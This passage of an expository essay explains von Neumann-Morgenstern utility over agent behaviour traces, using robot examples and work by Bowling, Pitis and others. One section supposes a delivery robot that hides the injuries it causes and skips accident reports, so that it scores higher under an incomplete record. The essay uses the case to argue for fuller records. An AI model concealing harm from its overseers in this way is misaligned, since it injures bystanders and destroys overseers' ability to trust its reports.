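# Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility over Behaviour Traces and Its Use in Designing Agents

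## Preferences, chance and records of what an agent does

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility assigns a number to each outcome so that a given person prefers one gamble over those outcomes to another exactly when its probability-weighted average is higher. Economists and philosophers mostly apply it to money, goods and other things a person might get. For someone building artificial agents, the outcomes are courses of behaviour, such as a robot's whole working day, a program's complete series of moves in a game, or everything a software assistant reads and does during a task. A complete record of one such run is a trace. The builder prefers some traces to others, but neither the world nor the agent is fully predictable, so the builder is really choosing between gambles over traces.

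Much of AI theory assumes that numbers can express what the builder wants. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal, the reward, as it can. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such a signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They start from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which concerns a single number for the whole trace, and need a further condition to split that number into rewards for each step.

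### The origin of the theorem

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern mathematically analysed situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. They needed payoffs that could sensibly be averaged over chance outcomes. In an appendix to the second edition (1947), they proved that such payoffs exist for anyone whose preferences meet certain axioms.

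The proof mattered because many economists had stopped believing in numerical utility. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in 1738 that people judge gambles by expected utility, but by the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility and reveal only an order of preference. If someone offered tea or coffee takes tea, the choice shows that they prefer tea but not by how much. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the solution to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than the order of the outcomes. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version. He and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as with a fair die, and in 1954 Leonard Savage extended their axioms to derive a person's probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences.

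### How a policy and an environment produce a lottery

In AI research, an agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions. Its environment is whatever receives those actions and produces the observations. Bowling and colleagues assume that the sets of possible observations and actions are finite, and define a history as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, written o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. Trajectory, run and trace are other names for much the same thing, though authors differ over whether the record should contain what the agent observed or what actually happened in the world.

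A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, after every possible past. The environment is likewise a rule that gives a probability for each next observation after every possible past. Both rules may depend on the entire past. Much work in reinforcement learning makes the narrower assumption that the current state of the world is enough to determine the probabilities of the next state.

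Take a sweeping robot that runs for two steps. Its only sensor reads either "dirty" or "clean", and the robot can either sweep or rest. The floor starts out dirty with probability 0.6. Sweeping a dirty floor cleans it nine times in ten. If the robot rests, a dirty floor stays dirty, and a clean one becomes dirty with probability 0.2 because people walk across it. All of that describes the environment. The policy is to sweep when the sensor reads "dirty" and rest when it reads "clean". Multiplying the chances of the four elements in turn gives the probability of each trace:

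| Trace | Chance of each element | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dirty, sweep, clean, rest | 0.6 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.54 |
| dirty, sweep, dirty, sweep | 0.6 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.06 |
| clean, rest, clean, rest | 0.4 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.32 |
| clean, rest, dirty, sweep | 0.4 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 | 0.08 |

The first and third factors in each row come from the environment, the second and fourth from the policy. Sixteen traces of this length are possible on paper, and the twelve that do not appear have probability zero. For a run of any length, with e for the environment's probabilities and π for the policy's, the same multiplication reads:

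P(trace) = e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

The vertical bar means "given that this has already happened". The result is a lottery over traces, which assigns each trace a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to one. A lottery may give one trace for certain.

The lottery a policy produces depends on the environment the agent runs in, so both must be specified. With a different policy, the same environment gives a different lottery. A robot that always rests leaves the floor dirty throughout with probability 0.6. One that tosses a coin to decide whether to sweep a dirty floor produces the first trace in the table with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.27. A change in the environment can also change the lottery. If the original robot is fitted with a worn brush that lifts no dirt, the probability of the trace "dirty, sweep, dirty, sweep" rises from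 0.06 to 0.6, although the robot's policy is the same.

Bowling and colleagues therefore keep goals and environments apart. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over traces, defined without reference to any environment; the environment only limits which lotteries are available. One policy is then better than another if it leads to a better lottery. Two policies that differ only in situations that never arise produce the same lottery, so they must count as equally good, a consequence not everyone will like. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues had published an example with two states and a single acceptable policy, where a rejected policy differed from the accepted one only in a state that neither ever reached. Bowling and colleagues reply that such a preference falls outside their assumptions, since it distinguishes between identical distributions of outcomes.

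The reply seems right for most practical purposes. Suppose someone wants a robot that would brake if a child ran out, but the robot works in a building that never has children in it. They usually want this because a child might get in one day, and if the probability of that is above zero, the braking robot and one that wouldn't brake produce different lotteries. Someone who still insisted on the braking robot when the probability was exactly zero would care about the policy itself, and utilities assigned to traces cannot express that preference.

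Finite records can't cover the whole of a run that has no natural end, so comparing such runs requires a convention. Bowling and colleagues cut both policies' runs off after n steps and compare the lotteries over the shortened records. The first policy counts as at least as good as the second if its lottery is at least as good for every n from some point onwards. They describe this as one simple approach among several. If the policies' ranking keeps switching as n grows, neither counts as at least as good as the other. Runs that end, such as a single delivery, avoid this difficulty.

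### The designer and the agent

Decision theorists normally use "agent" for the person who has the preferences, because in their examples that person also makes the choices. In this report, the agent is the machine, and the designer is the person or group whose preferences the machine should serve. The designer prefers one lottery to another if they would choose to bring about the first rather than the second. These preferences need not be selfish, and a designer may well rank traces mainly by what happens to bystanders.

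Bowling and colleagues call goals subjective when the party doing the maximising also holds the preferences, and objective when a designer holds them and sends a learning signal to a separate agent. "Objective" here means only that the preferences lie outside the agent; they still belong to somebody. When the goal is objective, the designer also has a stream of observations, which may contain more than the agent's. For example, a robot's bumper may register a knock, and the designer may read the next day that the knock broke someone's wrist. The same run has then left two records, and the designer's preferences concern the fuller one.

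A difference in information is one reason to keep the designer's preferences separate from the contents of the machine. Another is that an agent may contain nothing that resembles a preference. A robot that follows a printed table of instructions has a policy, and the policy produces a lottery, which the designer can like or dislike without assuming that the robot likes anything. Other agents contain numbers, such as a learned estimate of future reward, but these come from training and can fail to match what the designer wanted. If "what the designer wants" meant "what the agent maximises", the most familiar kind of failure, in which an agent pursues the wrong thing, would be impossible by definition.

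The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, applied to the designer's preferences, therefore implies nothing about how the agent works. If those preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function represents them even if no part of the agent computes it. An agent might also perfectly maximise the expected value of a function that doesn't represent those preferences, and so behave in ways the designer dislikes.

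Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have shown at length that human choices depart from the pattern the theorem requires, which is a possible objection to applying it to designers. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that follows in pursuing it, so people can have orderly goals and still act on them badly. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it helps less in practice, because a designer has to state the preferences, demonstrate them or choose between examples, and will do so with the same judgement that went wrong in the experiments.

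### The delivery robot

The sweeping robot shows where lotteries come from, but little hangs on a dirty floor. A delivery robot gives the designer more to worry about. It leaves a depot with one parcel, and its run ends in one of four ways, which the designer ranks from best to worst:

1. it delivers the parcel on time;
2. it delivers the parcel late;
3. it stays in the depot;
4. it injures someone.

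Each of these is shorthand for a complete trace. A real log would contain thousands of observations and actions, and no two on-time deliveries would match exactly. Treating all on-time deliveries as one trace means assuming that the designer does not care how they differ.

The designer has three policies to choose from. The fast policy takes the short route through a loading bay at full speed. The careful policy goes round by the yard at walking pace. The idle policy leaves the robot where it is. In this building they produce the following lotteries:

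| Policy | On time | Late | Depot | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.001 probability depends on both the robot and the building. It is the chance that somebody steps out from behind a pallet too close for the robot to stop. In an empty warehouse, the same policy would always deliver on time. At 0.001, a company that made a thousand fast deliveries a day would injure one person a day on average. The probability is given in the example, but a real designer would have to estimate it. A designer who estimated it wrongly would misdescribe the lottery, even if they were clear about the four traces.

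Lotteries can also be combined. If the designer tosses a fair coin before each run and sends the robot out fast on heads and careful on tails, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.4995 and late with probability 0.5, and someone gets hurt with probability 0.0005. This mixture is itself a lottery over the same four traces. Bowling and colleagues define a lottery only by the probability it gives each trace, so a coin toss followed by a risky run is the same object as a single draw with those three probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states this as a separate condition on preferences, requiring a person to be indifferent between two gambles that give the same results with the same probabilities, no matter how many stages each one has.

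Some of the designer's choices are easy. Careful beats idle, because the designer ranks a late delivery above no delivery and both policies give their result for certain. Fast against careful is harder, since the fast policy offers a very good chance of something better and a very small chance of something much worse. The usual way of settling it in AI is to give each trace h a number u(h), multiply each number by the probability of its trace, add up the products, and choose the policy with the highest total. That total is the policy's expected utility. For the careful policy it is just u(late), and for the idle policy u(depot). For the fast policy it is

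0.999 × u(on time) + 0.001 × u(injury).

For these three policies alone, it is nearly always possible to give each trace a number so that the policy with the highest expected number is the one the designer thinks best. A low enough number for injury puts the fast policy last and a higher one puts it first, so suitable numbers exist for any ranking of the three that places careful above idle and is not circular. This is harder when the same four numbers must also give the right answer for other policies and other buildings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers every lottery over the four traces, including ones that no robot in this building could produce, such as an even chance of staying in the depot and injuring someone. Numbers that order all these lotteries correctly exist exactly when the designer's preferences meet four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

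## Why a ranking of traces is not enough, and what the theorem adds

The designer ranks the delivery robot's four traces from best to worst: on time, late, depot, injury. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 match this ranking, and so do 100, 7, 6 and −40. Numbers that record only the order of preference are called an ordinal utility, and any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well.

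### When a ranking has numbers

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that every complete and transitive ranking of a countable set has an ordinal utility. A countable set is one whose members can be put in a list, even an endless one. The proof works down the list, giving the first trace 0. If the mth trace is better than everything before it, it gets m, and if it is worse than everything before it, it gets −m. If it falls between two earlier traces, it gets a fraction between their numbers, which always exists. A trace exactly as good as an earlier one shares its number. Conversely, a ranking that is not both complete and transitive has no ordinal utility, because the order of numbers is itself complete and transitive.

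Traces usually form a countable set. With finitely many possible observations and actions, as Bowling and colleagues assume, there are finitely many traces of each length, so we can list them all in order of length. The set becomes uncountable if a sensor can return any real number, or if runs never end, since even the endless sequences of 0s and 1s are too many to list.

Some rankings of an uncountable set of traces cannot be represented by numbers. Suppose a designer ranks traces by the force of the robot's hardest collision, and by delivery time only when two forces are exactly equal. Each force would then need its own interval of numbers, running from the slowest delivery at that force to the fastest, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. Fractions are countable, so only countably many forces could have an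 interval, but the possible forces form a continuum, so no assignment of numbers can match this ranking.

When the set of traces is uncountable, a complete and transitive ranking has an ordinal utility exactly when it meets a further condition, which the economist Gerard Debreu worked out in 1954. In Fishburn's version, there must be a countable selection of traces such that, whenever one trace is better than another and neither belongs to the selection, some member of the selection ranks between them. Fishburn admits that the condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation. Real sensors return finitely many values, so for robots the condition matters mainly when a mathematical model treats readings or time as continuous.

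### Ranks cannot choose between policies

Suppose the designer treats 3, 2, 1 and 0 as utilities and averages them. The fast policy scores 0.999 × 3 + 0.001 × 0, or 2.997. The careful policy scores 2 and the idle policy 1, so the fast policy comes first. If injury gets −5,000 instead of 0, the traces are still in the same order, but the fast policy now scores 2.997 − 5, or −2.003, and comes last. The result changes because averages depend on the gaps between the numbers, which are arbitrary in an ordinal utility.

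*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh, 2022) reduces the problem to three outcomes. If x is better than y and y is better than z, the ranking does not settle whether y is better than an even chance of x or z.

A ranking of traces settles some comparisons between policies. If one policy has at least as high a chance as another of reaching each rank or better, its expected score will be at least as high under any assignment of numbers that preserves the ranking. The careful policy beats the idle one in this way, and the fast policy beats a clumsier version of itself that injures people twice as often. The ranking can't settle the choice between fast and careful, because the fast policy has a better chance of an on-time delivery (0.999 against 0) but a worse chance of any delivery at all (0.999 against 1). Most decisions that require a designer's thought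 involve a trade-off like this, and to make them the designer needs preferences between lotteries as well as between traces.

### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be lotteries over traces. L ≽ M means that the designer considers L at least as good as M, L ≻ M that L is strictly better, and L ~ M that they are equally good. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

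- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1.

The independence axiom must limit p so that the third lottery, N, never has all of the probability. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh allow that case, but then both mixtures are N, so they are equally good even if the designer prefers L to M.

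Authors also count the axioms differently. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists six in its section *Preferences and Utility*. One of the extra two is indifference to the number of stages in a lottery, which Bowling and colleagues build into their definition. The other is monotonicity, which means that if L is better than N, a larger chance of L is better than a smaller one.

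Monotonicity follows from independence. Suppose L ≻ N, take probabilities p > q, and let X be the mixture pL + (1 − p)N. By independence, X is better than N, because replacing L with N in X gives N. Now mix X with N, giving X the weight q/p. By independence again, this new mixture is worse than X. Multiplying out the probabilities gives qL + (1 − q)N, so the smaller chance of L is worse.

Fishburn replaces continuity with a condition that does not involve exact indifference. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse, where each mixture gives both L and N positive probability. Given the remaining axioms, this condition is equivalent to continuity.

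The modern list of axioms includes independence, but Fishburn and Wakker (1995) point out in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it explicitly, even in their third edition of 1953, and that the omission caused great confusion. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each published the condition in 1950. Edmond Malinvaud resolved the confusion in 1952 by observing that independence follows automatically from von Neumann and Morgenstern's set-up.

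Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee even an ordinal utility for lotteries. The robot has only four traces, but their probabilities vary continuously, so there are uncountably many lotteries and the ranking must also meet Debreu's condition. For example, a designer who always chose the lower chance of injury, and considered the chance of an on-time delivery only to break exact ties, would have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that no utility function could represent. Fishburn notes that adding his version of continuity is not enough to guarantee a utility, but adding independence as well is.

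### The theorem

Take any set of traces, and consider all the lotteries that divide their probability among finitely many of them. The designer's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each trace h a real number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(h) u(h) ≥ Σ M(h) u(h).

Here L(h) is the probability of trace h in lottery L, and Σ means the sum over all traces. Such a u is a VNM utility. A second function v represents the same preferences if and only if v(h) = a·u(h) + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. This change of scale is a positive affine transformation.

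The "if" half, that anyone with a VNM utility satisfies the axioms, is quick to check. Suppose u exists. Expected utilities are real numbers, so ranking lotteries by them is complete and transitive. The expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N is p times that of L plus (1 − p) times that of N. Mixing L and M with the same N therefore scales the difference between their expected utilities by p without changing its sign, as independence requires. As p goes from 0 to 1, the expected utility of the mixture moves continuously from N's to L's, so at some p it equals that of any given lottery ranked between them, as continuity requires.

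This half of the theorem implies that a designer whose preferences violate even one axiom has no VNM utility, however carefully they choose the numbers.

### Calibrating the robot

The proof of the other half shows how to construct the utilities. The best trace gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, every other trace is exactly as good as some lottery between these two. That trace's utility is the probability of the best trace in the lottery. By monotonicity there is only one such probability, because a higher one would make the lottery better and a lower one would make it worse.

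For the delivery robot, the best trace is an on-time delivery and the worst is an injury. Suppose the designer finds a late delivery exactly as good as a lottery with probability 0.9995 of an on-time delivery and 0.0005 of an injury, and staying in the depot exactly as good as a lottery over the same two outcomes with probabilities 0.998 and 0.002. If an on-time delivery has utility 1 and an injury has utility 0, then a late delivery has utility 0.9995 and staying in the depot has utility 0.998. The expected utility is 0.9995 for the careful policy, 0.999 for the fast policy and 0.998 for the idle policy, so the designer should choose the careful policy and send the robot round by the yard.

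It remains to show that averaging these numbers gives the right answer for lotteries that the designer has not yet considered. Say a locked gate stops the careful robot one day in ten, so that it delivers late with probability 0.9 and stays in the depot with probability 0.1. Independence allows the designer to replace a trace inside a lottery with anything equally good, without making the lottery better or worse. After both replacements, only on-time deliveries and injuries are left. The probability of an on-time delivery is

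0.9 × 0.9995 + 0.1 × 0.998 = 0.99935,

and the probability of an injury is the remaining 0.00065. The fast policy has a 0.999 chance of the better result and a 0.001 chance of the worse one. By monotonicity, the designer must prefer the careful policy even with the unreliable gate.

The sum 0.99935 is also the expected utility of the careful policy with the gate. For every lottery, once the replacements leave only the best and worst traces, the probability of the best trace is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each original trace's probability times its utility. Ranking lotteries by expected utility is therefore the same as ranking them by this probability.

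The same utilities also apply to other buildings. If the chance of an injury on the fast route is r, the fast policy has an expected utility of 1 − r. It is better than the careful policy where r is below 0.0005, and worse than leaving the robot in the depot where r is above 0.002.

The designer can add a worse trace later without changing the existing utilities. Suppose the list omitted a trace in which the robot kills someone, and the designer judges an injury exactly as good as a lottery with probability 0.9 of an on-time delivery and 0.1 of a death. Then 0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × u(death), so u(death) is −9, and the other four utilities stay the same. Fishburn's general proof uses this method for sets with no best or worst member. It fixes two unequally good lotteries at 0 and 1, extends the scale to better and worse lotteries, and checks that the results agree wherever they overlap.

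The method finds the designer's utilities by assuming that the designer maximises expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as applying the principle backwards, and answers the worry that it is circular by noting that the method can fail. For example, a person might prefer the middle of three outcomes to every lottery between the other two, so that no odds would make them indifferent. In the robot's case, two answers from the designer fix the whole scale, and every other comparison tests it. A designer who gave those two answers and still preferred the fast policy to the careful policy with the locked gate would break one of the axioms.

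### What a change of scale leaves alone

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 500 and subtracting 499 gives another scale for the same preferences:

| | Original scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Depot | 0.998 | 0 |
| Injury | 0 | −499 |
| Fast policy | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Careful policy | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Idle policy | 0.998 | 0 |

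Both scales put the policies in the same order and give the same ratio between any two gaps in utility. On either scale, the drop from on time to late is a quarter of the drop from on time to depot, and the drop from depot to injury is 499 times the drop from on time to depot. The zero point has moved from injury to depot, so a negative utility has no special meaning, and it makes no sense to ask whether one trace is twice as good as another.

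*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 is 68, so the second temperature is double the first only in Celsius. An interval scale is one whose zero and unit are both conventional.

No other changes of scale are allowed, and the calibration shows why. Suppose that v also represents the designer's preferences. A trace h is exactly as good as a lottery with probability u(h) of the best trace and 1 − u(h) of the worst, so v must give it the value

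v(h) = u(h) v(best) + (1 − u(h)) v(worst).

The values v gives the best and worst traces determine all its other values, which are those of u stretched and shifted. By contrast, cubing the utilities on the original scale keeps the four traces in order but lowers the utility of late to about 0.9985. The fast policy still scores 0.999, so it would wrongly rank above the careful one.

### What the numbers mean

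A VNM utility summarises a person's preferences between gambles. A utility of 0.9995 for a late delivery means that the designer would accept a risk of injury of up to one in 2,000 to make that delivery punctual. A designer who finds this appalling has given the wrong odds and should move the number closer to 1. Neither 0.9995 nor −499 measures satisfaction or pain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as whatever can legitimately be averaged using probabilities as weights.

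The number need not match any physical quantity either. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that most people would rather have a million dollars for certain than an even chance of two million or nothing, although the average sums are equal. A second million might add less to their lives than the first, or they might dislike the risk. Both explanations lead to the same utilities, and people's choices alone don't distinguish between them. A designer may likewise prefer a certain delay of ten minutes to an even chance of no delay or twenty minutes, and then minutes of delay can't serve as the utility.

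Philosophers who use the theorem to argue that rational people maximise expected utility must also assume that the function it supplies is the person's true utility function. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a separate premise. Someone designing a robot doesn't need it. If the function orders the lotteries correctly, the policy with the highest expected value is the one the designer prefers, whether or not the numbers match anything in the designer's head. The premise would be more useful for adding one person's utility to another's, but the result would still depend on the arbitrary unit of each person's scale.

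The theorem shows that a utility function exists but doesn't supply a practical formula for it. The sweeping robot has 16 possible traces after two steps and 1,048,576 after ten, too many for a designer to calibrate one at a time. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that the theorem alone treats every trace as a separate item, so two traces that differ in one trivial action may have unrelated utilities. Any pattern in the utilities has to come from assumptions beyond the four axioms.

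### Infinitely many traces

Some ordinary policies produce lotteries over infinitely many traces. For example, a robot might push at a jammed door until it opens, with an even chance of success each time. It needs one push with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. The theorem as stated above allows the set of traces to be infinite, even uncountable, but each lottery may involve only finitely many of them. Under that restriction, utilities can be unbounded above or below.

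Unlimited utilities cause trouble in lotteries like the door-pushing one. In the classic case, the St Petersburg problem, a gambler tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the prize instead, which gives a finite result and makes the game worth $4. But logarithms also grow without limit, so faster-growing prizes bring the problem back. If the prize for a first head on toss n is e^(2ⁿ) dollars, its natural logarithm is 2ⁿ, and the average is infinite again.

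The same thing can happen with traces. Suppose a rover has an even chance of breaking down after each sample it collects, and its designer's utility for a run is 2 for one sample, 4 for two, 8 for three, and so on. This lottery, S, has infinite expected utility, and so does an even chance between S and the trace in which the rover breaks down after its first sample. Ranking by expected utility makes the two lotteries equally good, but independence requires the designer to prefer S. Continuity also fails, because any mixture that gives S a positive probability, however small, has a higher expected utility than any single trace.

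The simplest remedy is to limit the length of a run. With finitely many observations and actions and a fixed maximum length, there are finitely many traces, so every expected utility is finite. This covers most real machines, because their batteries eventually run down.

A designer who wants to keep infinite lotteries needs a more general theorem, and the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor supplied one in 1953. They replaced lotteries with the idea of a mixture set, which is any collection whose members can be mixed in any proportion according to three rules:

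- giving P all the weight results in P;
- the order in which the two ingredients appear makes no difference;
- mixing a mixture of P and Q with more Q gives another mixture of P and Q, with the weights multiplied out in the usual way.

Fishburn proves that preferences over a mixture set satisfy his versions of the axioms if and only if they have a utility u such that u(pP + (1 − p)Q) = p u(P) + (1 − p) u(Q) for all P and Q and every probability p. The theorem for finite lotteries is a special case. The members of the set could also be infinite lotteries, or policies that the designer chooses between by tossing a coin before the run. The designer who insists on a braking robot for a building that never has children in it could therefore have a utility for policies, though not for traces.

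This theorem assigns a number to every lottery, but its rule about mixing applies only to finitely many lotteries at a time, so the number for an infinite lottery need not be the average over its traces. One more condition guarantees that it is. If every trace in a lottery is at least as good as L, the lottery must be at least as good as L, and if every trace is at most as good as L, the lottery must be at most as good as L.

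This condition also rules out unlimited utilities. If utilities had no upper limit, there would be traces worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a lottery could give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each trace would contribute at least 1 to the lottery's utility, so the first n traces would contribute at least n, and the condition prevents the remaining traces from lowering that total. The lottery's utility would then have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out utilities with no lower limit. A designer who accepts all these conditions must therefore accept that, past some point, an enormous improvement in the best traces adds almost nothing to their utility.

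### Where the probabilities come from

All of this assumes that the designer knows the probabilities. Fishburn (1988) uses the standard labels, under which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is about preferences under risk, and Ramsey's and Savage's theories are about preferences under uncertainty. Under uncertainty, the designer is not given probabilities such as the 0.001 chance of an injury in the loading bay.

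Savage therefore starts from acts instead of lotteries. An act specifies a result for each possible state of the world. Sending the robot fast, for example, results in an injury if somebody steps out from behind a pallet and an on-time delivery otherwise. If a person's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, those preferences determine a utility for the results, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and exactly one probability for each event.

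Ramsey's method shows how preferences can reveal a probability. Suppose the designer already has the calibrated utilities and finds the fast policy exactly as good as something with a utility of 0.999. If c is the designer's probability that somebody steps out, then

0.999 = c × 0 + (1 − c) × 1,

so c is 0.001. Here the probability describes the designer's own confidence, which may be badly mistaken about the loading bay.

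Savage's result requires stronger assumptions. The person must have preferences between acts that nobody could perform, since any assignment of results to states counts as an act. His axioms also imply that utilities are bounded. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that nobody could seriously regard some of his axioms as requirements of rationality.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is enough for a designer with good records from many similar buildings. The records supply the probability, and the designer only has to say how bad an injury is compared with a late parcel. In a new kind of building with no records, two designers might disagree about the fast policy because one worries more about injuries, or because one thinks people are more likely to step out. Their preferences between lotteries with known odds would reveal a difference in how much they worry about injuries.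 If their preferences meet Savage's axioms, his theorem separates that difference from a difference in how likely they think people are to step out.

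## What a trace has to contain

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so the designer has to choose which set to use. Utilities can reflect only the differences that traces record. But recording more detail creates more possible traces, and the axioms require preferences between all lotteries over them.

### Whose record to use

The fullest record is a history of the world, which gives the state of the robot and its surroundings at every step. The final state alone is usually not enough, because the parcel may be on the right desk and everybody back at work at the end of the day even though the robot knocked somebody over at noon. World histories are the natural choice for a designer who cares about what really happens, but they are available only in a simulator. A mathematical model of the world also contains only the states that its author thought to list,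 so a designer who uses the model can't give weight to anything else.

The robot's own log of observations and actions is easier to get, and Bowling and colleagues use this log for subjective goals. But different events can leave the same log. Suppose sweeping sometimes throws a scrap of paper over the robot's sensor, which then reads "clean". The robot can then log "dirty, sweep, clean, rest" whether the floor is clean or is still dirty and the robot can't see it.

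The designer can deal with this by averaging. If a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, and paper accounts for one in a hundred of these logs, the log is worth 0.99. In any one environment, this value is right for every policy. The robot's actions depend only on what is in its log, so once the designer has the log, knowing the policy adds no information about what happened outside it. But in a print shop, where paper might account for one in five of these logs, the same log is worth 0.8. A utility for the robot's logs therefore has to change with the building, whereas Bowling and colleagues wanted goals that make no reference to the environment.

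For objective goals, the trace is the designer's own record, which need not include the robot's log. Without the log, a robot that hides injuries can have a higher expected utility than one that reports them. Suppose the designer sees only delivery times and accident reports, and the robot files the reports itself. A fast robot that reports every injury produces "on time, no report" with probability 0.999 and "injury reported" with probability 0.001. A fast robot that never reports anything, and carries on to its destination after hitting someone, produces "on time, no report" every time. The robot that reports injuries has the higher expected utility only if the designer values a reported injury above an on-time delivery with no report, which is absurd.

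Averaging can't fix this, because the meaning of "on time, no report" depends on whether the robot is honest. It means that nobody was hurt if the robot is honest, but leaves a one in a thousand chance of an injury if it isn't. The designer can fix the problem by also recording the robot's bumper readings and its decision not to report. Once the designer's record contains everything in the robot's log, the argument for averaging works again.

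### Risks that came to nothing

The main objection to traces in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) is that even a complete history of the world leaves out what might have happened. A complete trace records only how each chance event turned out. If the robot crosses the loading bay at full speed and nobody steps out, the run ends in an on-time delivery, just as it would in an empty warehouse. Someone could judge the run by what happened or by what could have happened, and Pitis finds it unclear which is right. Judging by what could have happened also means guessing how the robot would have behaved if somebody had stepped out. People who switch between the two standards may prefer one trace to another and also the other to the first, and no utility function can represent those preferences.

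The theorem accounts for the danger of a lucky run in the lottery, where the injury trace has probability 0.001. A judge who also lowers the lucky run's score because it was dangerous counts the risk twice. On the scale calibrated earlier, the fast policy scores 0.999 and the idle one scores 0.998. If the judge lowers the lucky deliveries from 1 to 0.998, the fast policy scores 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.997, which puts it below the idle policy and contradicts the odds the designer gave.

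Some designers object to danger itself, even when nobody gets hurt. People who work in a loading bay, for example, might reasonably resent a robot that keeps narrowly missing them. These designers need traces that record the danger people were exposed to. If they object to the robot speeding past blind corners, its speed at each corner is enough. But if they object to the probability of an injury, no log of the run contains it, because that probability depends on runs that didn't happen.

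Pitis replaces traces with what he calls prospects as the objects of preference. A prospect is a state paired with the policy the agent follows from there. The state is needed because one policy may be better from some starting points and worse from others, as the fast policy is better in an empty warehouse and worse in a loading bay. A prospect stands for the whole random process that follows, so none of the risks has been resolved yet. If preferences between lotteries over prospects satisfy the four axioms, the theorem gives each prospect a utility.

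This works only if preferences between prospects don't depend on how the agent reached the state, which Pitis assumes. Where the past does matter, he shows how to enlarge the state to include it. Two pasts lead to the same enlarged state if they end in the same world state and the designer ranks all later policies the same way after both. For example, if a robot has promised a customer to return by noon, and the designer thinks the promise should change how the robot behaves, the promise becomes part of the state. A world with finitely many states may then need uncountably many enlarged ones.

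Prospects can express a lot, but they are hard to use. The sweeping robot has 16 possible two-step traces. It has 1,024 deterministic policies, because it could face ten different pasts and has two possible actions after each. An agent only chooses between prospects that start from the same state, but the theorem also requires comparisons across states, such as between a careful robot at a blind corner and a fast one in the depot. Pitis imagines someone choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which state they will be in. He suggests that designers are in a partly similar position, since they can set an agent's internal memory to anything. But he concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences over such abstract objects in practice.

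A utility for prospects also need not be an average over traces, so knowing how the designer rates one policy may not help at all in predicting how they rate a similar one. Pitis adds three axioms that connect these ratings, chiefly to derive a form of discounting. One axiom makes two policies equally good if they produce the same process from the same state. This rules out a designer who insists on a robot that would brake for a child even where no child will ever come. For most designers, adding the missing fact to the trace seems easier than switching to prospects.

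### A fair coin

If a trace leaves out something the designer cares about, the designer's preferences may appear to violate independence. Diamond (1967) gave the standard example in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, as an objection to the economist John Harsanyi's application of the axioms to the preferences of a whole society. In a version of this example, the depot has one spare oxygen pump, and two patients, Ann and Bo, need it equally. The designer thinks it equally good for either patient to get the pump, but prefers tossing a fair coin to sending the robot straight to either of them.

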